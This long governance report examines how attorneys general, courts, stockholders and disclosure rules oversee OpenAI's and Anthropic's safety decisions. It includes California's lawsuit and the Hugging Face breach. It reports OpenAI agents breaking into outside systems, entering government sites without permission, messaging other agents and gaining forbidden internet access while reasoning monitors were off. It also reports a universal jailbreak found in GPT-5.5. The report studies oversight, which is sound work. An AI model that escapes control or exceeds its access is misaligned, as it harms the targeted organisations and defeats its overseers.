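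## Attorneys general, courts and public reports as outside enforcers

If a mission-holder ignores a danger it knows about, the people in danger cannot vote it out and usually cannot sue it. Two state attorneys general can act on their behalf in OpenAI's case, but no public official has that role for Anthropic, so the public depends on investors' rights and on laws that cover every company.

### Why a state official supervises a charity

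The owners of an ordinary company can sue when its directors misuse its money. A charity has no owners, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous and scattered to monitor it, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

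California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar role because California law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. He is responsible for protecting charitable assets and making sure that charities follow their founding documents. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), he said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI put safety first and used charitable assets for their intended purpose.

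California's attorney general also won a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state. According to the memorandum, the company provides California with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. An attorney general who forced OpenAI to slow down could therefore reduce the state's jobs and tax revenue. This conflict of interest is milder than the Foundation's because the state owns no OpenAI stock, but it also gives the attorney general a reason to favor growth.

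### What the memorandum gives California, and what it leaves out

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. Bonta can request more information and hire experts to review the plan, and the Foundation must reimburse the cost. He has no veto, so if he objects he must persuade OpenAI to change the plan or a judge to stop it.

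The memorandum also requires senior people from OpenAI Group to be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year. This schedule gives the office more frequent contact with the company's managers than with the nonprofit's directors. It includes no meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings took place or what they covered.

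The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation, so if OpenAI Group broke one of the promises, Bonta's most direct claim would be that the Foundation had failed to make the company keep it. Disputes go to the state's superior court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no end date and neither side can end it alone, but a later attorney general could agree to end it or choose not to enforce it.

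None of these terms lets the attorney general approve a model's release or requires OpenAI to tell him about it in advance. The Foundation pays for experts only to review the changes that require notice, so he could not bill it for an independent study of a model's safety tests. The memorandum also sets no fines.

If the committee cleared a model that Bonta considered dangerous, he could argue in court that its members had broken their duty to the mission. But a judge would probably defer to directors who had read and discussed the test results, and the model might be on sale for months before the ruling.

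Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he has the drastic option of reviving his objection if he finds that it hid something important. But investors have since put $122 billion into the new company, and few judges would want to unwind the recapitalization.

### The first year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It found the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. The table shows the other seven.

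| Commitment | Rating | Reason, and any later change |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | Potentially noncompliant | The charter contains the rule, but the Hugging Face breach and other incidents cast doubt on whether directors follow it |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | The services agreement is secret, and the nonprofit has no known oversight staff |
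| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business ties to OpenAI |
| The company reduces risks to teenagers | Partially compliant | OpenAI has added protections, but Florida's attorney general and others say they are inadequate |
| The company has a conflict-of-interest policy and three committees of independent directors | Uncertain | OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details or confirmed that the committees exist |
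| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Paul Christiano's appointment later that month met this requirement |
| The company publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | No report had appeared by early September |

The first rating is the most serious. It is also the hardest to prove, because staff could have caused the security breach through carelessness alone, without anybody thinking about revenue. Proof would have to come from board minutes or emails, which outsiders cannot see but an attorney general can demand.

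The annual report could have answered some of these questions. OpenAI Group must publish one at least once a year, showing its progress toward the mission. The first anniversary of the recapitalization passed on 28 October 2026, but no report appears to have come out, so the public still has no official account of what the safety committee has done. The memorandum doesn't set an exact due date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. It also doesn't require the report to mention the committee. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics, four of which concern the committee directly, but OpenAI could meet the duty with a report about medical research alone.

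Anthropic, which has no such agreement with a state, has already published its public benefit report for 2026.

The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates its case when it says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. Its evidence is a tax return released in November 2025 that left out the word "safely", which Fortune (2026) reported had appeared in every earlier filing. But the nonprofit's legal mission is in its certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum preserves, and Delaware's attorney general described that mission as including safe development. The tax return is weaker evidence of the mission than the certificate, but the omission is still a bad sign because the return is one of the few documents that a charity must make public every year.

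Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have answered these findings point by point. In 2025 Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after talks with the two offices and was better for them. Bonta showed his disapproval of OpenAI's conduct since then by suing the company in November 2026.

### California's lawsuit

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It alleges that they knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

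OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems, which supports his point about the industry but does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

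The suit also shows how little the memorandum's meetings guarantee. Bonta's office needed subpoenas to investigate the breach, and it says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI restarted its largest training run and released Astra between disclosing the breach on 21 July and being sued by Bonta on 16 November.

Bonta based the case on two California laws rather than on charity law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law bans conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

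If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. The court orders matter more for safety than the penalties do, because a judge could require better monitoring whether or not the Foundation asked for it.

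Suing the Foundation has given its directors a financial reason to supervise the company's testing, since the charity could have to pay for failures there. But any penalty would come out of charitable funds that Bonta is also supposed to protect.

Other officials have also relied on general laws. In June, Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These laws would apply in the same way even if neither company had a mission-holder.

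California's AI safety law, SB 53, also requires large AI developers, including both companies, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law with its Astra releases because it had not published promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

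A weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes the framework the state holds it to. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain found it narrower than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It omits, for example, the most important promise, which is to stop developing a model that reaches Critical capability. Because the penalties apply to the narrower document, OpenAI may face none for breaking that promise.

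### *Musk v. Altman*

Private citizens usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Even donors give up control of their gifts unless they attached conditions. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to get around this in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his gifts for a charitable purpose and that its leaders had betrayed that purpose by building a commercial business.

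The case did not undo the recapitalization or change who controls OpenAI. The Foundation still held its Class N shares in September, months after the trial. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public, since he owns a competing AI developer and would gain if OpenAI had to slow down or restructure.

The trial produced a lot of evidence, including Kolter's testimony about delays and details of Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The public has so far learned more about how OpenAI's safety committee uses its power from this competitor's lawsuit than from OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its stock, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

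### Stockholders who think the balance is wrong

To sue over the balancing duty, stockholders of a public benefit corporation need a minimum stake, which is 2 percent if the company is private. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. The Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon each hold enough, but Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to OpenAI and have little reason to slow it down. Smaller investors could pool their shares, but it would take a great many of them to reach 2 percent.

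In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough to sue on the company's behalf, so Anthropic's listing made it possible for even a modest investment fund to sue, and OpenAI's would do the same. A fund that cares about AI safety would have to buy early, because stockholders who bring these suits must normally have owned shares when the disputed decision was made.

Winning would still be difficult, because the statute's safe harbor would probably protect directors who read a risk report, discussed it for an hour and approved a release. Owning company stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest that would remove this protection. The fund would also need a way to measure the public benefit, and experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure it.

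OpenAI's mission-only clause might give stockholders a better case. The minimum holding applies to lawsuits over the balancing duty, and this clause is a separate charter rule that forbids balancing on safety matters. A small stockholder might therefore be able to sue if directors released a model early for revenue. Few may want to, because they would be asking a court to make the directors ignore their own profits as stockholders.

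### Who can take Anthropic's trustees to court

Attorneys general oversee charities, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't a charity, since its trustees must also weigh stockholders' financial interests. Delaware leaves enforcement of a purpose trust like this one mainly to whoever the trust agreement names, here chiefly the company and its larger long-term stockholders.

These enforcers have good reasons to sue trustees who are too strict. If the trustees replaced four directors to stop a profitable model, stockholders could ask a court whether the trustees had exceeded the Trust's purpose. Trustees who never challenged a release would cost the company and its investors nothing until an accident happened. Anthropic's board would also have to decide whether the company should sue, and the trustees elect most of that board.

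The right to enforce the trust thus protects investors from overzealous trustees much better than it protects the public from passive ones.

### What the stock market forces into the open

As a listed company, Anthropic must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission and promptly report events such as a director's resignation or a charter amendment. Before each annual meeting, it must tell stockholders which directors it considers independent, what its top executives earn and what business it does with its own leaders. Before the listing, Anthropic could choose whether to disclose these things.

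Investors who bought stock in the offering can sue for compensation if the prospectus contained an important falsehood, and they do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. If the falsehood caused the shares to fall 10 percent below the offering price, claims on $81.3 billion of stock could reach about $8.1 billion. Anthropic therefore has to be careful in what it tells investors about safety.

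The law punishes misleading statements about risk, but a company can avoid making such statements without reducing the risk. Warning investors that it might release models before it fully understood them would put Anthropic in a stronger legal position if one of those models caused harm.

Much of what would show whether the Trust works can also stay private. Anthropic must disclose information that matters to investors, but that might not include a danger it found in testing and fixed before release. It doesn't have to disclose the trustees' advice, their reasons for choosing or dropping a director, or a delay they obtained privately. Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect the minutes of Anthropic's board, but records of the trustees' own discussions belong to the Trust, not to Anthropic.

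OpenAI's public can see less, since the Foundation's annual tax return covers its finances and grants and says little about model safety.

If the Foundation or the Trust ignored repeated warnings from safety staff, California Attorney General Rob Bonta would have more power over the Foundation. He could subpoena its records and ask a court to hold its directors to their duty, even if OpenAI's share price never moved. He could investigate Anthropic for misleading the public, but not for the trustees' failure to act. Anthropic's investors could read in its public reports that the Trust had the power to replace directors, but most would have no reason to complain until the stock fell.

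OpenAI would have both a public supervisor and securities disclosure if it listed its stock in 2027. Anthropic could get closer to that by amending its trust agreement to let an outside body, such as an independent nonprofit, sue if the trustees neglected their purpose. Its stockholders would have to agree, even though the lawsuits could cost them money.

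## How outsiders can tell whether an owner changed a safety decision

An owner changes a safety decision if the decision would have been different without it. If OpenAI's managers plan to release a model in March and the safety committee makes them wait until June, the committee has changed the decision. If the managers had already decided to wait until June, it has not, even if it formally demanded the delay. Outsiders see a June release in both cases, so they can't tell from the date alone whether the committee changed it.

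Without the Foundation, investors would presumably elect OpenAI's board, and without the Trust, Anthropic's founders and investors would elect its board. But the managers, safety staff, laws and competitors would be the same, and they might have led to the same safety decision.

An owner can also influence safety decisions without visibly intervening. Managers who expect the committee to reject a model with weak safeguards may strengthen them before asking for approval. If the committee then approves every model, its record looks the same as that of a committee that always defers to managers, so outsiders cannot tell from the approvals alone whether the owner had any influence.

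An owner can also influence decisions without improving safety. In an abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". If he is right, the Foundation could change many decisions and still miss the dangerous ones.

### Ranking the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, recommend imagining a world where an explanation is true and another where a rival explanation is true, then asking in which one the evidence would be less surprising. Researchers often leave out the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman examined 56 articles on environmental politics and found that researchers tried to test rival explanations against concrete evidence in only ten, and asked which explanation made the evidence more likely in none.

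The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how well they separate an owner with influence from one without it.

| Evidence, strongest first | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Sworn testimony about what managers had planned | The witness misremembers, or has a personal interest in the story |
| A published veto | Managers wanted the delay too and let the owner take the blame, or a regulator was about to demand it |
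| A costly decision against commercial interest | Managers' own fears, government pressure, or worry about reputation and angry customers |
| An appointment | The company wanted a respected name or had a legal deadline to meet |
| A change to a safety policy | A new law, a competitor's policy, or managers' own reaction to an accident |
| An official statement | Reputation, or preparation for a lawsuit |
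| Silence | Confidentiality, lawyers' advice, or nothing to report |

Testimony is the most useful evidence because a lawyer can ask what the managers intended before the owner spoke, which outsiders rarely learn. The public heard Murati's account of Altman's false assurance about a safety review because she had to answer questions under oath. But someone has to sue first, and the lawyer has to ask the right question. If a witness only recalls asking for a delay, outsiders still don't know whether the managers would have delayed anyway.

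A published veto is most useful when the other side objects openly, because outsiders can then compare two plans. This happened in October 2025 at the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit foundation holds most of the votes. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which proposed its own chair to lead the company's board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk chair, board members to quit after dispute with top shareholder* (2025). American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reported that Lund said the two sides could not "reach a common understanding" about renewing the board, and that the foundation wanted more extensive changes than the board did.

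The Novo Nordisk Foundation clearly changed the outcome, but it wanted to revive sales of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The case is therefore no evidence that a nonprofit owner will overrule a board at the expense of profit.

Costly decisions are harder to interpret than they look. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns and mentioned neither the Foundation nor its committee. Several other things could have caused it:

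- **Management's own views.** Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both called for slower AI development earlier that month, according to Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*.
- **Government.** AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. In June his administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported.
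- **Reputation.** OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission.
- **Commercial caution.** Customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

The committee may have played a part, but the delay alone barely raises the chance that it did.

Appointments and policy changes rank lower as evidence because they happen before the safety decisions themselves. A strict new director may lose every vote, and managers may interpret a strict new policy loosely.

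Official statements are weak evidence because a company can choose the reason that sounds best. Fairfield and Charman discuss a similar problem in Australia, where John Howard's government said it would not ratify the Kyoto climate treaty because the United States had not joined. They judged this statement to be only weak to moderate evidence that fear of other countries' free-riding drove the decision. A business-friendly government could have opposed the treaty anyway and used the United States' absence as an excuse.

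An owner's silence is the weakest evidence that it did not change a safety decision. It is slightly stronger evidence after a serious incident, when an influential owner would have more reason to explain what it had done.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

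posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose someone thinks a safety committee is as likely as not to have real influence, which means odds of 1 to 1. The public then learns that the company delayed a model after the committee asked it to, as Kolter testified about OpenAI. Such a report might have a probability of 0.8 if the committee has real influence and 0.4 if it does not, since managers who already wanted to wait would also agree. The report is twice as likely if the committee has real influence, so the odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent.

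Suppose a serious incident later occurs and the committee says nothing in public. If the probability of that silence is 0.7 when the committee has influence and 0.9 when it does not, the ratio is about 0.78. Multiplying the previous odds of 2 by 0.78 gives odds of about 1.56, or a 61 percent probability that the committee has influence.

| Belief at the start | After the reported delay | After the silence |
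|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 67% | 61% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |

The sceptic in the first row and the believer in the last still disagree because neither piece of evidence is strong. Fairfield and Charman suggest that readers supply their own starting beliefs and that debate should focus on the likelihoods. The result is sensitive to the likelihoods. For example, if the probability of a reported delay under an uninfluential committee were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the person who started at 50 percent would end at 47 percent after both pieces of evidence.

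Rare evidence can be much more informative than common evidence. Suppose an influential committee has a 10 percent chance of publishing a veto in any year, and an uninfluential one has a 0.5 percent chance. If an outsider is initially 50 percent confident that a committee is influential, a veto would raise that confidence to 95 percent, while a year without one would lower it only to about 47 percent. The lack of public vetoes at OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence of a lack of influence.

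The method can mislead if it counts the same evidence twice. Five articles about Kolter's testimony are one piece of evidence, and the probability of silence should take into account that he has already testified. Political scientists have questioned how well Bayesian analysis works with this kind of evidence, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends it. The probabilities are still judgments, but writing them down lets two people see exactly where they disagree.

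### What research on other nonprofit owners found

Scholars of nonprofit owners can't see what one company would have done without its owner either, but they can compare many companies. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) examines 110 Danish companies controlled by industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that usually have control because the founder left them the business. The foundations' directors choose their own successors and typically earn nothing extra when the company does well, rather like Anthropic's trustees.

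Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies sharing no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent a year on their assets, compared with 3.8 percent for companies that shared more. Companies did best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. They suggested that such a foundation is independent but still well informed. At the OpenAI Foundation, nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

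They also scored each foundation on six features, including separate boards and offices, outside shareholders and a charitable purpose. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher and about 1.6 times the odds of a change of chief executive in a given year. This is some evidence that more detached foundations are stricter owners, though the data did not distinguish dismissals from retirements.

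Profitable companies might find it easier to afford outside directors and separate offices. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen used 1998 data on 84 of the companies. The foundations' scores that year predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict later scores. This makes it more likely that governance affected profit, although they warned that the gap between 6.4 and 3.8 percent was too large to be the effect of governance alone.

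Denmark's foundation-owned banks suggest that an owner may monitor a company poorly when the two share directors. The law once required most of a bank foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Of 17 savings associations that became stock corporations under this system after 1988, only six survived to 2009, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. The legislature dropped the requirement in 2011. The banks had other weaknesses, so shared directors may explain only some of the failures.

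Other research is closer to safety because it measures conduct as well as profit. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry. The foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings, kept up their environmental and social activities during the financial crisis, and promised larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* put the difference in overall ratings at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries.

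A founder who gives a company to a charitable foundation may already have run it conscientiously, and the same habits might have survived under another owner. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) found that foundation-owned companies did at least as well financially as comparable ones, but wrote that causes are hard to establish because ownership rarely changes and founders do not choose it at random. Several foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, funded the work.

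The findings apply better to OpenAI than to Anthropic. According to Copenhagen Business School, the legal scholars Mark Ørberg and Ofer Eldar think OpenAI increasingly resembles European foundation-owned companies, where a nonprofit controls a business and spends its share of the profits on charity. Anthropic's Trust receives no profits. The closest American parallel to the Foundation may be the Hershey Trust, which holds about 80 percent of the votes in the chocolate company and 28 percent of its equity, according to Bunk's *What Hershey’s Century-Old Philanthropy Reveals About OpenAI’s New $130 Billion Foundation*.

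Hansmann and Thomsen's score would not distinguish the two AI owners very well. Each would earn a point because its company has outside shareholders. The Foundation would earn another for its charitable purpose, and the Trust another for its separate board. Both would get two points, close to the Danish average of 2.1, or three with separate offices. The score also predicts profit, and an owner that delays dangerous models would probably reduce profit. A mistake at a brewery or a hearing-aid maker does not threaten millions of people, so the Danish results are weak evidence of how directors behave when a mistake could.

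The lesson about overlap probably applies to AI companies too, because a board that checks its own work is awkward in any industry. But outsiders cannot use the ratings gap in Thomsen's research to estimate the effect of the Foundation or the Trust. There are only two companies, and their owners differ in many ways, so outsiders have to examine individual decisions.

Legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream brand in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) summarizes their warning that unelected directors can override shareholders in pursuit of a social mission. Investors who fear this and people who hope for it both need evidence of whether an owner changed a safety decision.

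### Four questions for each decision

The same four questions apply to every safety decision at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each answer can be yes, no or unknown.

1. **Was the mission-holder informed?** It must have known about the danger early enough to do something. A briefing the night before a release hardly counts, and neither does a report that leaves out the worst test result.
2. **Did it have power to act?** Legal power is only part of the answer, as the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 showed.
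3. **Did it act?** Votes and vetoes count, but so do requests for more tests, private warnings to the chief executive and the replacement of a director.
4. **Did the outcome change?** The best evidence is a record of what the managers planned beforehand. Failing that, outsiders can look at companies without a mission-holder. If Google or Meta delayed a similar model in the same month, a shared cause such as government pressure becomes more likely.

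If the answer to the third question is no, the fourth is still open, because managers may have changed their plans to avoid an objection. To find evidence of that, outsiders would need drafts, emails or testimony in which managers discussed what the committee or the trustees would accept.

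## OpenAI's safety decisions since the recapitalization

The Foundation's safety committee has asked OpenAI to hold back models, possibly before the recapitalization. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI has signed a contract with the Pentagon, restarted tests that ended in a cyberattack, released its first model with Critical hacking ability and cancelled the next one. The committee's part in most of these decisions is unknown.

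### The delays that Kolter described

In November 2025, days after the recapitalization, Zico Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He said the committee's proceedings were confidential.

On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had asked for information or data before its final review on many other occasions, which had also delayed the model.

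So the committee was informed, had the power to act and used it. It probably also changed the outcome, at least the timing. The requests for data are better evidence of this than the formal requests, because Kolter said directly that the data requests caused delays. He said only that nobody pushed back on the formal requests, which would also be true if OpenAI's managers already wanted to wait.

A delay does not necessarily make a model safer, since the company may wait a week for data and then release the same model with the same safeguards. In his 2025 interview, Kolter had described the committee's power as delaying a release until the company put certain protections in place. If the two formal requests worked that way, they changed the safeguards as well as the timing, but nobody has confirmed this.

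The public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. Kolter had chaired the committee for about 20 months when he testified, 13 of them before the recapitalization. Both formal requests could therefore date from the old structure, when the nonprofit ran the whole business.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode who later co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's new commitments might be very important or might be just words on paper. The testimony makes it less likely that they are just words. But an order to wait that OpenAI's managers opposed would be a much harder test of the commitments, and no such order is known.

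### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered an end to contracts with Anthropic, according to a *Fortune* report that Not For Private Gain cites. In September the group asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed or influenced the contract. OpenAI is not known to have answered. There was almost no time for a careful review between Trump's order and the deal, although the talks may have started earlier.

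The committee's power over the contract depends on its terms. OpenAI could reasonably call the deal a commercial decision if it sold the military the same ChatGPT that it sells to offices. But if the contract required a model that refuses fewer requests, the deal changed a safeguard, and the committee should have had a say under almost any reading of "safety and security".

### Two disputed releases

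In February, OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. A watchdog claimed that the release broke California's AI safety law, and OpenAI disputed this.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. In six hours of testing its safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that, in its own tests with outside experts, the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

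The committee could have asked OpenAI to wait until the institute had finished. Kolter described such requests for data a few weeks later, but he is not known to have said whether GPT-5.5 was one of the models delayed.

### A weaker framework beside an old one

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California's SB 53 and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The older Preparedness Framework stayed in effect. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the new one "watered-down".

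| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangers, capability levels and safeguards | No such assignment |
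| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI kept the older framework and slowed its work on a valuable model in August to comply with it, so the critics went too far in concluding that the company was walking back its promises. Also, any company's lawyers would try to promise as little as possible in a document that carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

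The gap still matters because those penalties do not cover the broader document, so OpenAI's most important promises depend on its managers and on the committee. The last row became relevant within weeks, when a model that OpenAI used only internally led the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the text was 17 months old. It did not describe the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power to stop a release. OpenAI had also promised in the framework to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had added them. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain gave the company some credit for this, but objected that the rules should have come before the incident that showed they were needed.

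It is not known whether the committee approved the May document or asked for an update to the older one. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, so either step would have been a normal part of the committee's work.

### A delay that the government caused

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model series, GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had told several agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman wrote in a memo that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later. OpenAI then set the launch for 9 July. The White House had reportedly cleared the release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after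 delay*).

The outcome changed because of the government. The public knows that officials were worried about cybersecurity and roughly how long this delay lasted, but not why the delays that Kolter described happened or how long they lasted.

The date also makes it unclear what the committee knew. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in this series, took part in the Hugging Face attack, which began two days after the planned launch. OpenAI had already seen several warning signs. If the committee reviewed GPT-5.6 before the launch, it did so when even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not understand what the company's agents had been doing. OpenAI stresses that the version it sold to customers had protections that the company had switched off for its tests.

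### The Hugging Face breach

Most of the human decisions before the breach were small. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and tests continued |
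| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | After a crash, responders found that an internal server had been compromised at administrator level | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
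| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The decision to resume testing came four days before the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July. The staff who gave the advice of 27 June were deciding whether to continue a dangerous experiment, but they treated the decision as a routine technical matter. Their advice may have seemed reasonable at the time, because the agents were supposed to be attacking software and staff could expect some strange activity.

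OpenAI has accepted much of the blame. It wrote that the incident should never have happened and that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also said that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Not For Private Gain went further, calling the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It quoted an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

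The critics have the better argument about whether OpenAI could have avoided the attack, because stopping the tests on 27 June or keeping them stopped on 7 July would probably have prevented it. OpenAI could have taken either step without predicting exactly what the agents would do.

It is not public whether the committee knew about any of this before 20 July. Managers could not have explained a danger they had missed, but the committee could have asked a general question, such as which tests were running without monitors. OpenAI had published an article in March about monitoring its internal coding agents, so the subject was not obscure.

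The committee had a clearer role after the breach. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was investigating with oversight from the committee and regularly briefing it on new security controls and their effects. A week later, it promised to go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group when the review was complete. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, as promised.

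That report briefly describes the committee's general role in overseeing safety but does not mention any question it asked, change it demanded or decision it made. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike and given two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent investigation. OpenAI had strong reasons to do this even without a committee, since the breach was public and Hugging Face had reported it to the police. The committee was informed and acted, but nothing shows that it changed the result.

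OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a test. After one of the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not said when these decisions must go to the committee.

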